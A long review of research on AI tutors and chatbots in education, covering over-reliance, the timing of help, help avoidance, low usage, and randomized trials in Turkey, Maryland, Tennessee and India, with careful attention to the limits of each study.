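In unsupervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly rose by 85% relative to graph problems, while in supervised tests they fell. Rismanchian and colleagues consider this contrast decisive because they can think of nothing except AI that would raise unsupervised scores and lower supervised ones. But the two changes could have different causes. A student who uses a chatbot during an unsupervised test will score higher whether or not their knowledge has changed, and supervised scores on word problems could have fallen for another reason, such as weaker reading. The timing counts against this explanation, because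 the two kinds of problem showed no clear divergence before ChatGPT. However, with only about 300 supervised answers per quarter, a gradual earlier decline would have been easy to miss.

The placement data and the practice data also come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who copied exercises were the ones who got test questions wrong. There is strong evidence that students hand unsupervised work to chatbots, but much weaker evidence that they know less as a result.

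#### What a school tutor cannot control

Even a school tutor that withholds answers well can't stop students from getting them elsewhere. The students in the ALEKS records could paste a problem somewhere else without persuading a tutor to give the answer. Students have more reason to do this when their tutor keeps asking leading questions. A school can block other chatbots on its own network and laptops, but not on a phone at home.

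The old gaming detectors will not catch students who copy answers from a chatbot. Rapid guessing leaves a string of errors in the logs, and hint abuse leaves a string of hint requests, but a copied answer is right on the first attempt and needs no hints. The student therefore looks like one of the best in the class, and the mastery rule that once held back students who gamed the system now lets them advance. The only remaining clue is speed, which a student can hide by waiting a minute before typing.

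Rismanchian and colleagues suggest setting more problems that are hard to paste into a chatbot, but they note that this advantage may not last, since AI models can increasingly interpret images and operate a web browser. Supervision worked in their data, but supervising everything would be expensive, and they expect the cost to fall hardest on institutions with the least money. A school could instead have students do some of their practice in class and, every few weeks, give them a short supervised quiz on skills the platform has marked as learned. If the platform has marked linear equations as learned but a student cannot solve 4x + 7 = 31 in the classroom, the student needs a conversation with the teacher, however they completed the work at home.

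## Over-reliance: when help replaces the student's own work

Students can also learn less from a tutor even when they use its help as its designers intended. A student who is stuck on 3x + 5 = 20 asks for help, reads "subtract 5 from both sides" and enters 3x = 15. The tutor did the part of the step that required thought. If this happens on every problem, the student may finish the exercise and still be unable to solve 4x + 7 = 31 alone. Over-reliance means depending on help so much that performance without it suffers.

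### The assistance dilemma

In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who had both worked on Cognitive Tutors, coined the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of how much a tutor should tell a student. Giving information saves time and prevents errors, but withholding it makes the student do the thinking. Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026) write in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* that too much help can undermine independent learning, while too little can make a task too hard to learn from.

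Giving information tends to work better than withholding it when the student lacks an idea that the problem requires. Someone who has never seen an equation solved is unlikely to discover the method by trying numbers. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a synthesis of 40 studies in which feedback that explained the answer produced larger gains than feedback that only marked it right or wrong, or only gave the correct answer. It also cites an experiment on vector mathematics in which the students who knew least gained most from explanations.

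Withholding information tends to work better than giving it when the student has the necessary knowledge and needs to practise using it. Withholding can also help before a lesson. In research on "productive failure", students struggle with a problem before anyone explains it, which can prepare them to understand the explanation. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found moderate benefits from learning through failure.

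A student who copies a bottom-out hint skips the step, but one who studies it can use it as a worked example, a solved problem that shows how each step follows from the last. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people on four areas of mathematics, where the help was worked solutions. People who received ChatGPT's solutions gained 17%, against about 2% for people with no help. This supports showing solutions to people who would otherwise get no help, but the experiment did not compare solutions with hints.

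Older tutors balanced help with the student's own work by using faded worked examples. A student might first see 3x + 5 = 20 solved in full, then supply the last step of a similar equation, then the last two steps, and finally solve one alone. Stamper, Xiao and Hou (2024), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Feedback*, report that such examples made learning more efficient in earlier systems and deepened students' understanding. They contrast this with language model tutors that reveal more each time a student asks, until the reply is nearly a full solution. The student then gets the most help on the problems where they ask most persistently, whether or not they need it.

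### The Turkish high school trial

The best-known experiment on over-reliance took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. The study appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

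In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, and students then worked through practice problems. Afterwards they took an exam without notes or laptops, in which every problem closely resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades. The three groups differed only in the help they had during practice:

- **Control:** students had their notes and textbook, and no laptop.
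- **GPT Base:** students could use a plain chat window, where GPT-4 had the text of the problem and an instruction to help solve it.
- **GPT Tutor:** students used the same model, but its instructions also contained the correct solution and common mistakes, both written by teachers. The instructions told it to give hints a little at a time and never the full solution.

In their notes for a problem about parallel lines, for example, the teachers instructed GPT Tutor to begin by asking what the student knew about the slopes of such lines.

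| Average score | Control | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

These scores are adjusted for students' earlier grades. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%, but the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group on the exam. That 17% relative difference equals 5.4 percentage points, or about 0.2 SD, with an uncertainty range of about one to ten percentage points.

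GPT Tutor prevented most or all of this harm, but it did not help students learn more. Its group and the control group differed by 0.4 points, with a margin of error that runs from a loss of three points to a gain of two. A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that GPT Tutor more than doubled achievement. Walker and colleagues report a similar result at an American university, where early access to an AI tutor in a discrete mathematics course improved homework but had no significant effect on unassisted exams.

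The Turkish trial also doesn't show which safeguard mattered. GPT Tutor was given correct solutions and instructed to withhold answers, and no group had only one of these safeguards. A developer who copies the instruction to withhold answers but leaves out the teachers' notes is using a design the trial didn't test.

#### Copying or wrong answers?

Students who used GPT Base might have done badly on the exam because they learned wrong methods from its mistakes. To measure its accuracy, Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 practice problems. It answered correctly only 51% of the time.

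GPT Base's mistakes lowered students' practice scores, as one would expect if they copied its answers. But its users did not do measurably worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems it tended to reason wrongly about. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although students who were following the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. The researchers conclude that students were using GPT Base as a crutch.

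That is the likelier explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the main result. The researchers' analysis implies an exam loss of 3.5 points for a problem that GPT Base always got right. That is about two thirds of the average loss, and chance could explain it.

The chat logs support the crutch explanation too. Most GPT Base conversations included a request for the answer or a repetition of the question. Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages, spent 13% more time with it and, over the four sessions, increasingly asked for help with their own attempts. Some GPT Base students were probably seeking answers deliberately, but they had no safeguards to bypass, because the program gave answers to anyone who asked.

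A current model would get far more of these problems right, which would reduce the risk of copying a wrong answer but make copying more rewarding. Better models alone are therefore unlikely to prevent over-reliance.

### The university trial

The University of Maryland developed an AI assistant and planned to offer it to all 40,000 students. According to Barshay, the provost asked the education researcher Jing Liu to study it first. In autumn 2025, Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses, in subjects including English, mathematics and biology.

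In their trial of 2,379 undergraduates, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Participation in the learning management system, the website where a course keeps its materials and assignments, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student with access would rank at about the 36th percentile for grades and the 18th for participation among students without access. The estimated loss in grades was larger for first-generation students, whose parents did not complete college.

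Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant displaced other learning activities. Students who can ask it what a chapter says have less reason to read the chapter, and those who get quick answers to their questions have less reason to discuss them with classmates. Students in Maryland may therefore have skipped some of the work altogether, whereas those in Turkey did the assigned practice but relied on the chatbot instead of thinking it through themselves.

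Other explanations could account for part of the result. Students who study just as much might click less on a course website because they ask the assistant for a deadline instead of looking it up. Where instructors give credit for online participation, participating less would lower students' grades even if they knew just as much. Final grades also don't measure only what students can do without help, and with only 30 instructors, a few strict markers could affect the comparison. Still, AI help usually improves coursework, so a fall in grades is a stronger warning than a fall in website visits alone.

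Course tutors do not always have this effect. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports no detectable change in engagement, which the researchers measured by attendance, completed homework or time online, depending on the class. Engagement fell by an estimated 0.07 SD (95% CI −0.35 to 0.20), so a drop as large as Maryland's is very unlikely in those classes. One possible reason is that instructors fit a tool they design around their course's existing work, while a general assistant competes with that work.

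The Maryland result applies to schools mainly where students work alone. A tutor cannot easily displace a lesson when a teacher sets the task and walks around the room, as in the Sierra Leone trial, where scores rose. But a 16-year-old doing homework can ask the tutor about a chapter instead of reading it, much as an undergraduate can, and probably has less practice at studying alone. A school that introduces a tutor for homework should therefore check whether students still do the reading and exercises they did before.

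### When immediate answers worked better

Cao, Koedinger and colleagues tested whether a tutor should give hints first and hold back the answer, as the Turkish trial might suggest, and found the opposite. They recruited 199 American college students online, with an average age of about 32, to learn how pictures and words work together in teaching materials. The students did 13 tasks and received feedback written by GPT-5 after each response.

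One group immediately got the correct answer, an explanation and suggestions. The other group first got encouragement and hints, and got the answer and explanation only if they were still struggling. On a 20-point test straight after the tasks, the immediate-answer group averaged 11.2 and the hints-first group 10.4, adjusted for earlier scores. The difference is roughly 0.3 SD, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 50.

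The hints-first group found the feedback more encouraging and felt more independent. They also reported more mental effort, but this did not improve their scores. They submitted three or more responses on an average of 2.1 of the 13 tasks, against 1.5 in the other group, and people who did this more often scored lower. Cao and colleagues suspect that some students were guessing instead of using the hints. But people who find the material hard also need more attempts, and repeated attempts explain only a small part of the gap in scores.

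The immediate-answer group may have learned more because they read more explanations, not because they saw the answers sooner. They got a full explanation even when their first response was right, while students in the hints-first group who answered correctly got praise and some advice for further learning instead. A student who guesses correctly on a multiple-choice question needs the explanation as much as one who guesses wrong.

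The Berlin experiment by Fischer and colleagues also favoured earlier help. Walker and colleagues report that students who had the chatbot throughout the 25-minute session outperformed those who had to read alone for the first ten minutes. But waiting also cut the second group's time with the chatbot by 40%, so they may have done worse because they had less help, not because they had it later. They also got access after ten minutes whether or not they had understood anything by then.

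### Experiments on the timing of help

Other researchers have varied when students get help, with mixed results. Rotter and colleagues had 105 university students in Spain read three short texts about social media and self-image and answer questions on each. One group could use a chatbot at any time, a second had no access to it, and a third could use it only when software unlocked it. The researchers had trained the software on simulated students, rewarding it for waiting until a student had struggled and penalizing it for giving access too early.

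After a drawing activity meant to clear their short-term memory, everyone answered nine questions without help, one of which the researchers later excluded because of an error. On the other eight, students with unrestricted access averaged 4.0 correct answers, those with timed access 5.1, and those with no access 5.3. Timed access was clearly better than unrestricted access, but no better than having no chatbot. It may have helped mainly by reducing chatbot use, since students with timed access sent an average of 2.5 requests, compared with 11.3 in the unrestricted group, and 43% of the timed group never used the chatbot.

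Two features of the experiment could exaggerate the harm from unrestricted access. The researchers strongly encouraged students to use the chatbot whenever it was available, so some probably used it more than they otherwise would have. They also gave everyone in a session the same condition, and there were only nine sessions. One unusually tired or distracted group could have affected the result, and the analysis does not account for this because it treats students as independent.

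Singh and colleagues asked 97 graduate students in an online data science course to write a hint for someone whose program contained mistakes. Some students worked without AI, some could open a GPT-4 hint at any time, and some had to write their own hint before seeing GPT-4's and revising. About 45% of the hints written without AI identified none of the mistakes, compared with 25% when students could open GPT-4's hint at any time and 12.5% when they had to write their own first.

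Better hints did not lead to a clear difference in learning. On the final test, students without AI averaged 5.70 out of 10, those who wrote first 5.67, and those with AI on demand 4.75. The lower score with AI on demand is consistent with over-reliance, but the analysis included only 55 students, and chance alone would produce differences like these about one time in six.

Students still deferred to the AI even when they wrote first. In both groups with AI, students struggled to find mistakes that GPT-4 had missed, even obvious ones, such as rounding a result when the assignment said not to. One student who had written a correct fix deleted it after reading GPT-4's hint.

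Walker and colleagues summarize three more experiments. Rai and colleagues (2026) varied whether a programming tutor offered hints when students seemed to need them or waited for a request. Meyer and colleagues (2026) gave German high school students AI feedback on essays either immediately or after the same delay as feedback from a teacher. Morris and Maes (2026) delayed feedback on code that adults had written after a tutorial.

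| Experiment | Timing compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | Chatbot from the start or after ten minutes | Higher scores from the start |
| Rotter and colleagues | Chatbot at any time or when software allowed it | Higher scores with timed access |
| Singh and colleagues | AI hint on demand or after an attempt | No significant difference in learning |
| Rai and colleagues | Hints offered by the tutor or only on request | No significant difference in learning |
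| Meyer and colleagues | Essay feedback immediately or later | No significant difference in writing |
| Morris and Maes | Code feedback immediately or later | More complex code after the delay |

These experiments do not support a general rule that later help is better. They also test different kinds of delay: ten minutes of reading, a failed attempt at a question, and a wait for essay feedback. Only the failed attempt shows that a student has tried to solve the problem.

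### Possible reasons for the conflicting results

No experiment has tested competing explanations for these results against each other, so what follows is inference.

The most likely explanation is that help does the most harm when it can produce the work a student has to hand in. In Turkey, students earned marks for practice answers, and GPT Base supplied answers on request. In Berlin, students had to understand a text, which a chatbot could not do for them. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, students had to respond to each task before they received any feedback, so nobody could start by asking for the answer. Two other results fit this explanation. Contractor and Reyes found that undergraduates who used AI mainly to draft an essay wrote better essays with it, but Walker and colleagues report that this advantage disappeared when the students later wrote without it. In Brazil, business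 students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT finished in 3.2 hours instead of 5.8, but scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

Prior knowledge may also matter, though the data only weakly support this explanation. The Turkish students were reviewing topics their teachers had already taught and had just watched a teacher solve an example, so they needed practice more than another solution. The students in Berlin were learning from a text, so explanations were more useful to them. But Bastani and colleagues found little or no difference between types of student. In an experiment on learning to program that Walker's team reviewed, unrestricted ChatGPT widened the gap between students with more and less prior knowledge. If beginners always benefited from more help, one would expect the gap to narrow.

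The quality of the guidance could also explain why hints did better in Turkey than in the experiment with GPT-5. Walker and colleagues point out that Turkish teachers supplied the guidance for GPT Tutor, while GPT-5 generated its own. A teacher who knows that students often misread the slope of a line can prepare a question about that, whereas a hint like "You're on the right track, think about the principle" may only delay the explanation. In a trial with 241 German students in grades 7 to 9, adding prompts about motivation or learning strategies to a chatbot, without changing how it explained the subject, did not improve learning over standard ChatGPT.

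*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a large meta-analysis, found little evidence that GenAI's effect on learning depends on the type of task. The effect did not differ significantly between problem-solving tasks and tasks about acquiring knowledge. These categories may be too broad to capture the distinction that matters, since a problem-solving task can either require an attempt before help or let students ask for the solution immediately.

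A cautious design would combine what worked in the different experiments. For 3x + 5 = 20, the tutor would ask for an attempt, give a specific hint based on a teacher's knowledge of common mistakes, and then explain the full solution if the student was still stuck. The student would then solve 4x + 7 = 31 without help. This avoids the answers GPT Base gave without requiring an attempt, and the long series of vague questions that can leave a student guessing. Researchers could test the design by randomly varying whether students must try first and whether they get a hint or a full explanation, then comparing all four groups on an unassisted test.

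### Why students misjudge what they have learned

Students often do not notice their over-reliance, so they cannot easily correct it themselves. In Turkey, the GPT Base group did worse on the exam than the control group but did not believe they had done worse or learned less. The GPT Tutor group did no better than the control group but thought they had done significantly better.

One reason is that students judge their learning by how well practice went, and help makes practice go well. A student who solves ten equations with a hint on each sees ten correct answers, but cannot tell from them how many they would have solved without the hints.

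A worked solution can also create a false sense of ability because following a method is easier than producing it. When "subtract 5 from both sides" is on the screen, the student only has to recognize that the step makes sense. In an exam, the student has to think of it without a prompt. Rereading the solution makes it more familiar, which adds to the student's confidence but gives no practice at recalling the step.

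In the experiment in Spain, Rotter and colleagues asked students whether they thought each of their answers on the final test was right. Students with unrestricted chatbot access judged correctly on 5.2 of the eight questions that counted, compared with 5.8 for students without a chatbot and 6.0 for those with timed access. Students with unrestricted access overestimated their total by 1.3 answers, almost exactly as much as students without a chatbot, which suggests that the problem is not simply overconfidence. A student who cannot tell which topics they have understood will spend revision time on the wrong ones.

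Encouragement can make the misjudgement worse. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, students who got hints first felt more independent than the others, although they did worse on the test. A tutor that praises students after every assisted step gives them one more reason to think they can manage alone.

A tutor could give students better evidence of what they can do alone by regularly setting a problem with the chat closed. The student would predict whether they could solve it, then see the prediction beside the result. A student who had followed ten solutions would learn from even one such problem whether they could solve an equation unaided.

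## Low use, help avoidance and the teacher's part

Over-reliance harms only students who use a tutor's help, and many students hardly use it. A student solving 3x + 5 = 20 may try 8x = 20, then 3x = 25, then 3x = 17 as the next line without ever clicking the hint button that would explain the step. Researchers call it help avoidance when students need available help but don't ask for it. In recent American trials, some students never logged in to an AI tutor, and others practised for months with one available but rarely sent it a message.

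### Help avoidance and the Help Tutor

Most tutoring systems let students decide when to ask for a hint. Aleven and Koedinger (2000), in *Limitations of Student Control*, found that students using a geometry tutor often didn't ask for one even after several mistakes. When they did ask, they tended to skip the general hints and go straight to the most specific one, called the bottom-out hint. The same student can therefore avoid help while it could still teach them something, then use the bottom-out hint to get past the problem.

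Avoiding help can be sensible when a program penalizes students for using it. Many programs treat a request for help as a wrong answer, and on a multiple-choice question, guessing is often quicker than reading a hint. In *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024), Laurence Holt describes a class where students could watch videos about ideas they struggled with. Few did, because the program counted a video as a hint and deducted points, which could send them back to the start of a problem set.

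The student model has to discount assisted answers, but students who see that they lose points for asking for help will stop asking. A program could lower its internal estimate of a student's skill without changing the visible score, although students may still notice that they get more practice problems after asking for help.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon tried to teach students to ask for help at the right time by adding a program called the Help Tutor to the geometry version of Cognitive Tutor. It gave students immediate feedback on mistakes in how they sought help, such as guessing repeatedly on an unfamiliar step or clicking through hints too fast to read them. *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2011) reports a first test with 58 students. The program's judgements of how well students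 sought help agreed with independent measures, and students' use of help improved.

Aleven, Roll and colleagues report in *Help Helps, but only so Much* that students used hints more deliberately, but their geometry did not clearly improve. The team also tried a larger package, which taught students about good help-seeking and had them judge their own need for help. Students learned more about how to seek help, but they learned no more geometry and sought help no better when working on paper.

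One explanation is that students already knew how to use help well but preferred a right answer now to better understanding later. The team raised this possibility in 2007, in a passage that LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* reproduces. If this is correct, more advice about when to ask for help will achieve little. Another possible explanation is that the hints taught too little for better use of them to matter.

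### The 5 percent problem

Studies of practice software often report results only for students who used it as recommended. For these students, Holt lists mathematics gains of 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.22 for i-Ready, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.14 for IXL. In the Khan Academy study, which covered 99 school districts, only 4.7% of students met the recommendation of at least 30 minutes a week. Holt calls this the "5 percent problem" and reports that the share is similarly low for the other products.

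If 5% of students gained 0.26 SD and the rest gained nothing, the average gain across a district would be 0.013 SD, too small for any school to notice. Even the gain for the 5% is doubtful because, as with Goblins, the regular users may already have been more motivated. Holt suggests they might have done just as well with pencil and paper.

The students who use software most are sometimes those who need it least. In Washington, DC, the heaviest users of a program called Zearn were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in high-income areas, although the Khan Academy study found no such pattern. A Harvard study of DreamBox found that differences in use depended more on what teachers and schools did than on students' preferences.

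Education Next also points out a gap in the federal rules for buying programs for low-performing schools. The rules require evidence from at least 300 students but set no minimum for the share of users those students represent. If 4.7% of a vendor's 10,000 users use the program as much as recommended, the vendor can report on those 470 students and leave out the other 9,530.

### Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee schools

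A trial avoids the 5 percent problem if researchers compare everyone they assigned to the software with everyone they did not, however much anyone used it. *One Click Away*, by Philip Oreopoulos of the University of Toronto and Nina Low of the consulting firm Charles River Associates, reports a two-year trial that did this in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Middle school students there who are behind in mathematics attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each of 18 schools, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. This produced 53 clusters, each one grade in one school, 28 with Khanmigo and 25 without.

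Khan Academy chose exercises for each student based on their scores on MAP, a standardized test that the district gives three times a year. Students could open a chat with Khanmigo beside any exercise. It was set up to reply with hints and questions without giving the answer. The other grades kept their usual remedial sessions. In 14 of the 18 schools, those sessions included other practice software, such as IXL or Zearn.

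Students in the Khanmigo grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week, close to the recommended amount. Each term, they gained 1.3 national percentile ranks more on MAP than students in the other grades. The extra gain per school year was about 0.06 SD when both years were combined and 0.08 SD in the second year alone. The first year showed no clear gain, as in the RAND trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, but the difference between the two Khanmigo years could easily be due to chance.

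These averages include students who had left the remedial sessions because their scores had improved. By the last term, about 40% of the students assigned to Khanmigo were no longer attending. On average, students were in the sessions for about 61% of the year, so Oreopoulos and Low estimated the effect of a full year of participation by dividing the second-year gain of 0.084 SD by 0.61, which gives about 0.14 SD. This assumes that students stop benefiting when they leave. If what they learned continues to help them, 0.14 SD is too high.

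The evidence for a gain is not strong. If the program had no effect, chance would produce a difference as large as the 1.3 percentile ranks about one time in 20 to 25, depending on the statistical method. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) had calculated in their analysis plan, *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education*, that the trial could reliably detect only effects of 0.16 SD or more. The final estimates were more precise than that calculation implied. However, the plan is dated May 2026, after four of the five terms, so it offers less protection than usual against choosing an analysis to suit the data.

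The plan named Tennessee's state test as a second main outcome, but the August 2026 version of the paper does not yet include those results. They matter because MAP scores determined what students practised on Khan Academy, so the practice may have matched MAP unusually well, while the state test has no such connection to the platform.

### How students used Khanmigo

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 students' messages to their practice records. Nearly all of these students (96%) tried the chat at some point. The median student, however, wrote to Khanmigo on about one practice day in three, and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. When students did write after a mistake, the median conversation contained only three student messages.

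| What the student sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as a request to check an answer | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Bare answers may not indicate low effort, because Khanmigo's questions invite short replies. A student who types "6 x 8" when asked how they got 48 is answering the question properly. The 17% figure is also an imperfect measure of help avoidance, since some students will have spotted their own slip and others could ask the adult in the room. Still, these students were all behind in mathematics, and more than half of their exercise sessions contained a mistake, so it is hard to believe that they rarely needed help.

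Students had to click to open the chat until January 29, 2026, when Khan Academy made it open automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages, overall or after mistakes, or in how many they sent once they had started. This suggests that the extra click was not the main obstacle to using the chat, although they compared the same program before and after the change rather than running an experiment.

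### Why the trial cannot isolate the AI

No group in the trial used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off. Students with Khanmigo also had different exercises from students in the other grades, a different way of choosing them and a more uniform routine. The trial therefore measures the combined effect of Khan Academy, Khanmigo and these other differences.

Oreopoulos and Low attribute the gain mainly to practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor estimated that an hour of practice raised MAP scores by 0.0047 SD on average, and by 0.0086 SD in the classes that used the time best. The Tennessee figure is 0.0072 SD per hour, so practice alone could account for the gain. But the Tennessee estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.015 SD, so it doesn't rule out a useful contribution from the tutor.

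Among the students with Khanmigo, those who mastered one more skill a week scored 0.015 SD higher at the end of the term. The number of chats had no link with scores once the researchers adjusted for skills mastered. That adjustment could hide a real benefit, because a useful chat would presumably raise scores by helping a student master skills. Struggling students may also chat more than others. A third group with the same exercises and no chat would have shown much more clearly whether the chat helped.

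### Khan Academy's response

Sal Khan had already told the education news site Chalkbeat that the AI tutor was a "non-event" for most students. In his reply to the trial, *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he emphasizes the 0.14 SD figure and argues that 0.06 and 0.08 understate the result. He also stresses that most of the comparison schools were using other software, so the trial measured what Khan Academy added to products the district already had.

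Khan is right about the comparison, which was more demanding than in most trials of AI tutors. But the reply describes 0.14 SD as the result for students who stayed in the remedial sessions for the whole second year. Oreopoulos and Low avoided comparing only those students, because the ones who improve most leave the sessions. For a district deciding whether to buy the program for similar sessions, 0.06 to 0.08 SD is the better forecast, since its students will leave too. At about $15 per student per year, even an effect that small may be good value.

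Both sides attribute the low use to students' reluctance to seek help rather than to the quality of the tutor. The trial cannot confirm this, because it did not measure whether Khanmigo's replies helped. Nearly every student tried the tutor and most then used it sparingly, which would also be expected if they found it unhelpful. A tutor that answers a question with another question gives a tired student more work. Students in the university biochemistry course resisted the stricter of their two tutors more.

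Khan Academy has since redesigned its classroom product so that Khanmigo takes part in practice even if students don't open it. Khan writes that all its partner districts will use the new version this school year. Khan Academy introduced this version after the Tennessee trial ended, so the trial's results do not apply to it directly. In the NUMI experiment, a tutor that appeared after mistakes had only a small and uncertain effect on later test scores.

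### Reading tutors used for minutes a week

The Tennessee students spent their sessions on the software, but students in other trials often did not. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two such randomized trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. The researchers expected students to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Some students worked alone, while others worked in small groups with a human helper, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. The helpers were staff of an after-school program in District A and middle school students in District B.

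| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the trial | 174 | 181 |
| Working alone: ever used the tutor | 61% | 53% |
| Working alone: average minutes a week | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes a week with a helper | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Extra stories read a week with a helper | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The provider says that students typically start to benefit at 30 minutes a week. Helpers raised the number of stories students read by 71% in District A and 80% in District B, even though check-ins and discussion took up about half of each session. But use was so low to begin with that the extra time came to about 22 minutes over the whole study in District A and 98 minutes in District B. Reading scores did not improve in either district. Carly Robinson, the lead researcher, told Chalkbeat that students never came close to the amount of use needed to test whether the tutor works (*Research on AI tutoring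 ran into a problem*, 2026).

Low use doesn't necessarily mean the children disliked the tutor, because many sessions may never have taken place. Most of the shortfall came from weeks without any use, and children in grades 1 to 5 don't set their own timetables. On average, students used the tutor in only four or five weeks of studies that lasted 14 to 31 weeks. In weeks when students working alone did use it, they averaged 13 minutes in District A and 26 in District B. Use also varied greatly between schools. In one District B school, students working alone averaged 18 minutes a week and those with a helper averaged 27, though the comparison included only 25 students.

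Among students working alone, those who used the tutor tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education. A school that judged the tutor by its regular users would therefore be looking mostly at stronger readers.

Susanna Loeb, another of the researchers, says in LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (2026) that very low take-up is the biggest finding about AI tutors so far. The company behind Amira, a widely used AI reading tutor, replied that extensive earlier research shows AI tutoring can be effective when schools implement it well. The article links this claim to Kulik and Fletcher's review. The review's main average leaves out poorly run implementations, so it is poor evidence about schools where half the students never log in.

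### Supervised practice in India

The best evidence that adults can solve the problem of low use comes from government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. In 2023–24, Khan Academy gave teachers there training, a helpline and awards for high-performing schools. Only 44% of the 27,309 registered students opened the site that year. Internet and electricity supplies were unreliable, registering students took time, and teachers had other priorities.

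Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, then randomly assigned 28 of 83 schools to receive a "lab-in-charge", a part-time worker whose only job was to make sure students practised. This person ran two Khan Academy sessions a week for each class in grades 6 to 8, kept students off games, reported technical faults and assigned suitable exercises. Students could also earn certificates, medals and earphones for regular practice. The other schools had the same access to Khan Academy but no lab-in-charge.

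Students in the supervised schools used the site for 47.4 minutes a week, compared with 7.2 minutes in the other schools. They also mastered about one more skill per hour. After 31 weeks, they scored between 0.33 and 0.47 SD higher in mathematics, depending on the analysis, at a cost of about $14 per student.

The lowest estimate, 0.33 SD, is the best guide for a government considering the same policy because it includes five schools that dropped out for lack of devices, internet access or support. The 0.44 SD estimate excludes six schools that the researchers suspected of cheating on the first test, four of which were also among the five dropouts. Even the 0.33 SD estimate covers only 56% of enrolled students because the rest did not take the final test, though the share missing was similar in both groups. One of the three researchers works for Khan Academy.

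Extra practice time does not fully explain why the gain was so much larger than in Tennessee. The supervised students did about 19 more hours of mathematics practice over the 31 weeks, a gain of roughly 0.02 SD per hour, which is about three times the Tennessee figure. In Tennessee, the comparison group was also getting small-group help and often used similar software, so Khan Academy had less to add. The lab-in-charges may also have helped by choosing exercises and following up on weak results. Students who live at school and have few competing demands may also be easier to supervise than students elsewhere.

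The Indian program used ordinary practice software, not an AI tutor. Its results show how much an adult can change students' use of that software, but not whether an adult could also get students to ask a chatbot better questions.

More practice also stops helping at some point. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite an experiment in which 45 minutes of computer practice a week improved learning, but 90 minutes brought no further improvement.

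### Helping teachers to notice and act

Few school systems can put an extra adult in every computer room, and use may fall when that adult leaves. When Mindspark, another Indian program, cut back its lab staff in the third year, students' use fell by about half and took months of close monitoring to recover. According to the development economics site VoxDev, it is still an open question how schools can get students to practice regularly with only their existing staff. The site suggests training staff continuously instead of once and having a principal who protects practice time.

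Coaching teachers is one option. *One Click Away* cites a 2024 study by Oreopoulos and others in which training and supporting teachers to organize computer practice raised students' practice time and achievement. Another option is to add remote human tutors. *Human-AI Tutoring Improves AI Tutor Use and Learning Outcomes* compared students who had both human tutors and an AI tutor with students at the same school who had only the AI tutor. Robinson and colleagues cite that paper among studies in which human support generally increased use and the number of tasks students completed. In those studies, students spent the whole session on the software, whereas in the reading trials the helpers used part of the session for conversation.

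More practice time does not by itself help a student who quietly repeats the same mistake. A teacher walking around a class of 25 mostly sees students looking at equations, and only those willing to ask for help raise their hands. The tutoring software's records are more informative because they include every error and hint request.

In 2018 Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven reported an experiment with smart glasses for teachers whose classes were solving equations with an intelligent tutoring system. The glasses displayed symbols above students' heads to show, for example, that a student was idle, misusing hints or wheel-spinning. The experiment included eight teachers and 286 middle school students in 18 classes. Some teachers had the full display, some had glasses that let them monitor the class without this analysis, and some taught without glasses.

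Students whose teachers had the full display learned more than students in either of the other groups. The gap between students who started out stronger and weaker also narrowed, which is consistent with the glasses directing teachers to students who would not have asked for help. The Help Tutor had tried to change students' behaviour, whereas the glasses enabled teachers to help students even if they kept avoiding help.

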